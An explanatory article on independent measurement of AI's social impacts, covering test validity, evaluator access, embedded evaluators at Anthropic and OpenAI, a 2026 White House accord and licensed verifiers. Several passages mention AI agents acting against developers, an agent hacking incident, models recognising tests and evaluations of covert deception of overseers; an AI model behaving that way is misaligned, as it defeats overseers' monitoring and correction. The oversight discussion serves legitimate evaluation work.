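# Independent measurement of AI's impacts

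## What AI companies measure, and what measuring an impact requires

Independent measurement of AI's impacts means that people with no stake in an AI company find out how its systems affect workers, voters, job applicants and others. At present the companies do much of the measuring themselves. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable general-purpose models, write and run many of the tests that buyers and governments use to judge them, and hold most of the records of how people use them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains get stricter outside scrutiny than these models do.

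When a company releases a model, it usually publishes test results in a document called a model card or system card. Most of those results concern what the model can do, with much less on its social effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. On each of seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data, a source scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little detail on method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the labour behind data and content moderation, and reporting on environmental impact fell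 sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee at a for-profit developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

The two averages probably overstate the difference in diligence between developers and outside researchers. A developer's report lost marks for every topic it omitted, whereas Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on those same topics. They also graded how much each source disclosed, not how good its tests were. Still, outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what the computing cost and who did the labelling. All seven topics concern the model or how it was made. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out the effects on people and institutions once the model is in use,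 which are harder to measure.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An evaluation is any empirical test of an AI system, including benchmarks, field studies and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. For example, counting how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice is an evaluation. An auditor would compare that rate with the rate the company promised or a law required.

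Not everyone uses "evaluation" and "audit" this way. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024). Two described evaluation as part of auditing, and two others described auditing as part of evaluation. The experts agreed more widely that an audit goes beyond the model to how a company develops, releases and governs it.

Testing is first-party when the company that built the system does it, and third-party when an organization with no stake in the system does it. Many arrangements fall in between, for example when the company picks the outside tester, pays for the work or decides what the tester may publish.

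### From a test score to an effect on hiring

A capability is something a system can do in a test, while an impact is a change in the world that happens because people use the system. Suppose a company sells a model that screens job applications and reports that the model's verdicts matched the answer key for 95% of the applications in the company's own test. That score measures a capability, but its meaning depends on where the answer key came from. If the key records what past recruiters decided, the score measures agreement with recruiters, including their mistakes. If it records who later did well in the job, the score measures how well the model predicts job performance. And if only 5% of the test applications were good, a model that rejected every application would also score 95%.

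Estimating the effect on hiring also requires knowing which applicants employers use the model on. If a model correctly classifies 95% of suitable applicants and 95% of unsuitable ones, an employer with 1,000 applicants, 200 of them suitable, would get a shortlist of 230, of whom 190 (83%) are suitable. If only 20 of the 1,000 were suitable, the shortlist would have 68 people, of whom 19 (28%) are suitable. The second employer's recruiters would mostly interview unsuitable applicants, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Its accuracy may also drop if the applicants write differently from those in the test, or come from a different country or trade.

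A model's impact also depends on who uses it and how they set it up. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs through two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, under two procedures. In the first, the model judged each application in a single step. In the second, one AI agent acted for the employer and another for the candidate, and the two exchanged evidence before deciding. The share of applications that passed was higher with two agents, rising from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Opus 4.7. The two-agent procedure also rejected some applications that the single step had passed, so it was not simply more lenient. These results show that a model's score does not by itself determine which applicants reach a human recruiter. The résumés were artificial and nobody was hired, so the evidence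 covers only screening decisions.

Companies often offer review by a human recruiter as the safeguard, but the evidence on its effects is mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters working by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more so when the recruiters deliberated longer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode a job test more often made worse hires on average. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns the gender balance of a list and the second the quality of the people hired. The review proposes an experiment to compare recruiters alone, recruiters who see the AI's prediction, and recruiters who see the prediction with its supporting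 evidence, and to check whether they defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others.

Finally, measuring an impact requires knowing what the AI is being compared with. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé screening. The gain might be much smaller for an employer that already interviews every applicant by telephone, and passing an interview is not the same as doing the job well. Some field experiments also measure what happens after the interview. Jabarian and Henkel, for example, had an AI voice agent conduct interviews, left the hiring decisions to human recruiters, and followed the applicants through job offers, starting work, retention and productivity. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* treats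 results of this kind as stronger evidence than accuracy on stored data, though each comes from particular jobs and platforms.

All of this would still describe only the employers studied. If the tool helps one firm hire a better accountant, another firm may have lost that accountant, and total employment may not have changed. If most large employers buy the same model, an applicant it misjudges could be rejected by all of them. Researchers cannot detect either effect from a single employer's data.

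The same layering appears outside hiring. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with misinformation. A tester can check whether a model's statements are true from its output alone. Learning whether people believe them requires experiments with people, and learning how far they spread requires studying the wider media system. The paper cites a count of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023, fewer than 6% of which took account of how people interact with the system. The count is three years old, and the share may well be higher now.

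### Whether a test supports a claim

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim based on it. It depends on the claim as well as the test, so a good test can be invalid evidence for an ambitious claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, sets out three questions for judging validity: What exactly is the claim? What did the company test? Does the test support the claim? Under the first question, the guide distinguishes things that can be measured directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence or reasoning, which tests can only measure indirectly.

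The paper's worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA has no open-ended questions and doesn't cover medicine or engineering. A high score gives little support to the claim that tends to reach the public, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning.

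Salaudeen and colleagues break the third question into five kinds of validity, and the screening model gives each of them something to bite on:

- Content validity: do the test applications cover the range of jobs and careers that the model will meet?
- Criterion validity: do the model's verdicts line up with an accepted yardstick, such as later performance at work?
- Construct validity: is the model picking up suitability for the job, or something that travels with it, such as polished English?
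- External validity: does the score hold up at other employers and in other countries?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the score, and does it systematically put some group at a disadvantage?

The company's 95% supports the claim that its model agrees with an answer key. The claim "our model finds good candidates" requires evidence on at least the middle three questions, and "our model improves hiring" also requires the comparison with an alternative. There is no formula for judging whether the evidence is good enough. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own grades for GPQA as subjective, and two careful people could grade the same evidence differently, which seems a good reason for someone other than the seller to do the grading.

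### What an evaluator may see

The facts needed in the hiring example are held in different places, and an evaluator's level of access determines which ones they can get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual levels of access to a model. The lowest is the public product, which anyone can test, but only after release and with the company's safety filters and usage limits in place. Black-box access before release lets an evaluator question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete, so the evaluator can inspect the model's internal activity and retrain the model to see what it can do.

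Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability that the model does not readily display. Charnock and colleagues add that access to the model is of little use without background information and time. When Anthropic was preparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week with it.

This scale suits questions about capability, but it has no obvious place for usage logs, which often matter more than a model's internals for measuring impacts. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures, defines "grey-box" differently, as access to a deployed system's logs, standing instructions and traces of its actions, but not to the underlying model. Someone with the complete screening model and no logs could learn what it is able to do, but not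 how many people it has turned away. A business that deploys another company's model typically has these records, while a regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong typically starts with only inputs and outputs.

The remaining layer of access is to documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and figures on the use of computing power, and to interview employees, so that they depend less on the company's word. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think this level is not yet feasible. More limited reviews have already taken place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of a later report, from February 2026, METR also saw five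 passages omitted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

The deepest access so far goes to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company much as employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team this access. Anthropic says the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk staff. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review one group of tests, those for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's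 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Evaluators may see evidence that the public cannot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which is better than relying on Anthropic's but doesn't let them check the evidence themselves.

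### Who measures today

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps the parties that produce or rely on AI test results and what each can observe. In this map, regulators see neither a model's true capabilities nor how well it serves its users, and act on published scores, incident reports and news coverage. The rougher map below covers only those who do the measuring.

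| Who measures | What they mostly study | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Capabilities and dangerous behaviour of their own models | The model and its usage logs, but little of what happens to people afterwards |
| Academic groups | Bias, harmful content, field experiments | Public products, open models, data from partner organisations |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Dangerous capabilities, companies' safety practices | Whatever a company agrees to show them |
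| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Safety and security before and after release | Some unreleased models, often by agreement |
| Statistical agencies | Employment, wages, firms' use of AI | Whole economies, but seldom which AI system anyone used |
| Journalists | Incidents, and gaps between promises and conduct | Public products, documents, sources inside companies |

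Nobody in the table has everything the hiring example requires. The AI company has the model and perhaps the logs, the employer knows whom it hired, and the statistical agency knows who has a job. Much of the argument over who should measure AI's effects is about who may combine the model with these records and who sets the terms for doing so.

Four views dominate the debate over who should test AI systems. Supporters of company-led testing hold that the companies know their systems best and should lead the work, with outside evaluators they invite, as signatories of a White House accord pledged to do in September 2026. Supporters of licensed private verifiers want independent private bodies to check the companies against set criteria, under a licence that the government can revoke. Supporters of public institutes want governments to employ their own experts and test the systems themselves.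 Others would rely on academics, journalists and security testers, and want the law to protect those who examine AI systems without asking the company first.

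## The case for measurement led by the companies, with invited outsiders

Supporters of company-led testing rarely argue that outsiders are unnecessary. The fullest statement of their position is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies. The Forum writes that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and that outside assessments can complement their work but do not replace it.

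### What a company can do that an outsider cannot

AI companies have their models before anyone else does, and until recently outsiders mostly tested the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that can be too late. Companies use models on their own projects long before release, so a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do serious damage before any outsider has tested it. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the version outsiders would normally have tested. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. A model may also recognise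 that it is being tested.

Apollo concludes that outsiders should work inside the companies rather than leave them to test alone. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was preparing to offer this service. But supporters of company-led testing rely on the same premise, that the most useful evidence is inside the company and appears early.

Some of that evidence is also unsafe to publish. Anthropic says that information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as with details of computing power and training. It favours showing the evidence to a few evaluators and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. The argument for this is strong for tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because the questions and the best answers would be useful to an attacker. It is weaker for commercial secrets, because keeping them protects the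 company more than the public.

A company's main advantage in measuring effects on workers or job applicants is its usage records. Users who typed private details into a chatbot also have good reason to want few people to read them. But a company that holds the data may not report what it contains. Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports low scores on topics where the developers had most of the facts.

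Finally, a company can test as fast as it builds and can act on what it finds. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The next day Sam Altman said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Outside review takes longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and concerned the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. That delay matters little for a slow effect such as a change in employment, but it is long enough for a frontier company to release another model. The halted rollout is evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but outsiders cannot count how often a company has received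 a similar warning and gone ahead.

### Three jobs for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of outside assessors into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the company's own tests. They may rerun them, review the method, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff might identify the step at which most attackers would get stuck and write questions about the laboratory work involved. A reviewer would ask whether the questions test that step or only general knowledge of microbiology. If the model scored just below the company's danger threshold, the reviewer might repeat the test, since small changes in wording or settings can change the score. Each method misses something. Reviewing a test's design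 will not uncover mistakes in running it, and reviewers who rely on documents learn how the company intended its safeguards to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI that automates research. An invited reviewer can therefore disagree publicly with the company, at least about a warning sign.

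Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method. A company might check that its model refuses direct requests for the recipe for a dangerous chemical. An outside tester could ask for it piece by piece over a long conversation, or write the compound's name in an alternative notation. In other cases the outsiders design the whole test. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. When two groups reach the same conclusion by different methods, that conclusion is less likely to be a quirk of one method than if the outsiders had only repeated the company's test.

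In supplementation, outsiders provide knowledge or staff that the company lacks. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might design a test for a risk that the company's AI researchers had not recognised. The specialist is there to help the company make its assessment, not to judge whether it is right.

A company can truthfully say that it "worked with outside experts" in all three cases, but only confirmation and robustness give an outside judgement of its claims. The Forum also lets the company choose the mix. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from the danger thresholds, with more independent testing as a model gets close. Since the company's own tests usually show how close the model is, an error in them could also reduce the outside testing that might have caught it. The Forum even allows a company's own employees to carry out "open-ended" robustness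 tests if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original ones, which may be good practice but is not third-party testing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies made outside checks a public promise. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection, which Rugaber and colleagues describe in more detail. Each company promised to:

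- put "robust internal controls" on its models
- monitor the models' safety internally
- partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg justified the accord by saying the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", though the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

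The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

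The order of these steps is awkward because an audit needs criteria, and the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so each company will also write at least some of the criteria for its own audit.

The accord probably changes some companies' practices more than others'. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers. Nvidia and SpaceX had not taken part, so an outside auditor may be a bigger step for them.

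### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had invited evaluators into their offices, on different terms, before the December deadlines were set. The METR team at Anthropic has six members. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic limits this right to narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower publishing rights.

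OpenAI gave its four assessors separate assignments. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, compared with six weeks for Transluce. The table compares the assignments. The details for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI come from the company's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

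| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
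| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions on request, and no results on models that OpenAI has not released |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's general terms, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

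By the Forum's categories, Goodfire's assignment looks mostly like supplementation. Transluce's is confirmation, since Transluce reviews tests that OpenAI designed, although it may also use some of its own. Apollo will test OpenAI's models independently, which is closer to robustness.

Transluce's terms with OpenAI are one example of what an invitation can involve. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish those results, so the public loses much of the benefit of Transluce seeing a model early. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of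 the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will read them.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce may similarly report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These rights seem to be the most valuable part of the agreements, because they let readers learn of a refusal even when the evidence stays secret.

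Redactions weaken some reports much more than others. In the four-company pilot of early 2026, METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its October study of AI's role in Anthropic's research, by contrast, most of the key evidence stayed secret. METR could still say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

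### Who chooses the evaluator, and what counts as independent

Under all these agreements, the company picks the evaluator and must agree to the scope. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR therefore cannot restrain Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies, citing METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

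The point about authority is right, since METR can publish an objection but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But the record on whether METR is too close to Anthropic to object is somewhat better than Gyges's argument would predict. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's October study also prompted concern about how near the leading companies are to AI that builds better AI on its own. Outsiders could hardly have done that study without an invitation. These cases do not rule out the subtler problem that a company may replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one when an agreement ends.

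To address the concern about independence, Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This definition is reasonable, but Anthropic wrote it, and it leaves out social ties. Payment by the company also creates incentives, even when evaluators own no shares. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for such evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

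Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to the employee-level access that Altman pledged on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about safety might well stay silent under that rule.

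OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are assessing. This reply has some merit, because an evaluator with a narrow question does not need every document. But people often learn what to ask from informal conversations, and Von Arx complains that the programme restricts those. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but insists that they do not meet Altman's pledge. The follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader and deeper access, will be an early test of whether the relationships deepen as OpenAI expects.

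Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a related gap in the accord, which does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope, and present a favourable report as an independent audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and outside review of the assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and stands to gain from such rules. That is more a reason to be cautious about the proposed rules than to doubt the gap, which the accord's first few months have already illustrated. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which is plausible, and Anthropic can make the same claim for METR's much wider access.

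Supporters of the accord can answer that it is too early to fix definitions. Amodei said at the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work and that methods are still changing. A strict rule written now might exclude capable evaluators or lock in poor tests. This argument is fair for technical methods but much less convincing for conflicts of interest. Financial auditing has had rules on those for decades, and a company could adopt them without waiting for better tests.

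A larger limitation, which has had less attention, is that the published assignments, the Forum's report and the accord don't require a company to show outsiders the usage records that make it so well placed to study effects on workers, voters or job applicants. The assignments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, mostly during training and use inside the company. The report covers severe risks such as biological weapons, and the accord covers safety controls. A company could meet every deadline in the accord without letting anyone find out how many applicants its model had rejected.

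## The case for licensed private verifiers

An AI company that invites outside evaluators chooses them and can replace them when the agreement ends. Supporters of licensed verifiers want the law to set the terms instead. A private body would need a licence to assess AI systems, would have to show that it was competent and independent, and could lose the licence for poor or biased work. Such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

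Brundage and colleagues want auditing firms and nonprofits to do the verification, so that the public need not depend on companies "grading their own homework", or on governments having enough technical expertise and moving quickly enough. They also think publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by reading a company's confidential books and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

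The evidence so far only partly supports the argument on speed. Private evaluators have moved fast. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding evaluators on 12 September 2026. About a month later, the company announced that it had begun giving METR's team access. The rules have moved much more slowly. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a California licensing bill, backed by the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that stalled in 2025. A later version became law in September 2026, and the state has until 2028 to decide what an IVO must do to qualify. Under a licensing scheme, a government doesn't need to hire its own testers, but private verifiers still have to wait for it to write the rules.

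### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues published the most developed version of this idea in January 2026. The auditors they propose would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, such as for cyberattacks; unintended behaviour that harms users or others; theft of models or user data; and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. For each, an auditor would check whether the company's claims are true, and then compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

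The audit would cover the whole company, because a model could pass every test while the company guards it badly against theft or uses a more capable version internally without proper monitoring. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

The paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, so a company could do badly in a high-level audit. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes even less for granted, but neither level is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the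 baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-2 auditors would need to see much of what companies now keep secret, including training details and records of how managers made safety decisions. To protect this information, a company might show some documents only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It might also use an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to share, though the auditors would then need some way to check the summaries. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to observe a cooling-off period.

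When the paper appeared, practice fell far short of this. Most outside assessments used only public information and public products. Companies that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The best assessments reached only AAL-1, the proposed minimum. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, but it still depends on an invitation. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, organisations that would gain from more auditing. That is a reason to be careful about how much auditing they recommend, though it hardly affects their account of how far practice fell short.

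### One verification from start to finish

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an independent verification organization (IVO) should work. It starts from how a model is used, since the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an IVO. An IVO should not be used where the developer's own tests or existing rules are good enough. One might be needed if, for example, a retailer uses a model to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs and the law requires an independent check of whether the model rejects suitable women more often than suitable men.

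The IVO writes a plan that states the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It records the plan before testing begins and must justify any later change, which makes it harder to run many tests and report only the convenient results. An oversight body, which also decides who qualifies as an IVO, checks that the IVO plans to request no more information than it needs to answer the question.

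The IVO then requests access to the evidence it needs from both the developer and the retailer. The developer has the version records and the error rates from before release. The retailer has the logs of whom the model rejected, the complaints, and the records of how often recruiters overruled the model.

Suppose the retailer refuses to hand over its logs because they contain personal details. It must then propose an alternative, perhaps a sample of a thousand applications with the names removed. If the IVO suspects that the retailer could pick a flattering sample, the dispute goes to an arbitration authority, whose decision is final and legally binding. The arbitrator might order the retailer to let the IVO read the complete logs in a controlled "data vault" that limits copying. The European Union's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for online platforms, which may ask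 to change a researcher's data request but must suggest another way of meeting it.

The IVO then carries out the tests. It may notice something the plan did not anticipate, such as a penalty for applicants with employment gaps. The report can include this, but separately from the planned tests, because a pattern found during open-ended searching is more likely to be a coincidence. For each serious fault, the report also describes the evidence that would show the company had fixed it.

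The companies get a set period to correct the faults or dispute them with reasons. If the developer changes how the model treats employment gaps, the IVO tests again to check that the penalty is gone and that the change has not created a new problem, say for older applicants. A dispute about the substance of a finding goes to a panel of other IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation. Anything unsettled stays visible in the record.

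Finally, different readers get different versions of the findings. The oversight body and the company under assessment receive them in full, and so does the relevant regulator or court if the company must take corrective action. When a case involves both a developer and a retailer, each sees the findings on its own system without the other's confidential information. Standards bodies get anonymous results pooled from many evaluations. The public gets a structured statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and the limitations. Rejected applicants see only this public statement, so a woman with a gap in her employment might not learn that the model had penalised her for it.

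Kalkar and colleagues also propose that companies pay into a common fund instead of hiring their own IVO. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in this procedure do not exist yet or have no mandate to do the work. Their organisations carry out or promote evaluation, so they too have an interest in its growth.

### What a finding covers, and when it should be inconclusive

This finding would apply to one version of the model in one retailer's hiring process. Kalkar and colleagues insist on this limit because a change in the model, the settings or the applicants can change the result. In the earlier hiring example, a model that was equally accurate for two employers gave one a good shortlist and the other a poor one. An IVO that certified the model after studying only the first employer would have misled the second.

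The limit on versions would leave most certificates out of date most of the time if every release cancelled all earlier findings. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a company could release six models between annual audits.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and would expire automatically if one stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals, with an extra review after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would detect smaller changes in between. This seems workable for a company's procedures but harder for effects on people, which may take months to appear in records.

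An IVO must also be able to report that it has insufficient evidence. If it could only pass or fail a system, a company with something to hide might benefit from withholding its logs, since the IVO would have no proof of a fault. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely records when asked, which impeded later audits. The agency may not have been hiding anything, but an auditor without adequate records should not have to pass the system.

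A company has little reason to open its records to a verifier unless it is penalised for an inconclusive result. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, so at least one of these would have to impose the penalty.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have not waited for a licensing law to say what they need. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

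- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control, and take no payment that depends on their findings. No frontier company owns or governs them or gives them other significant business.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and the redaction process has a time limit.
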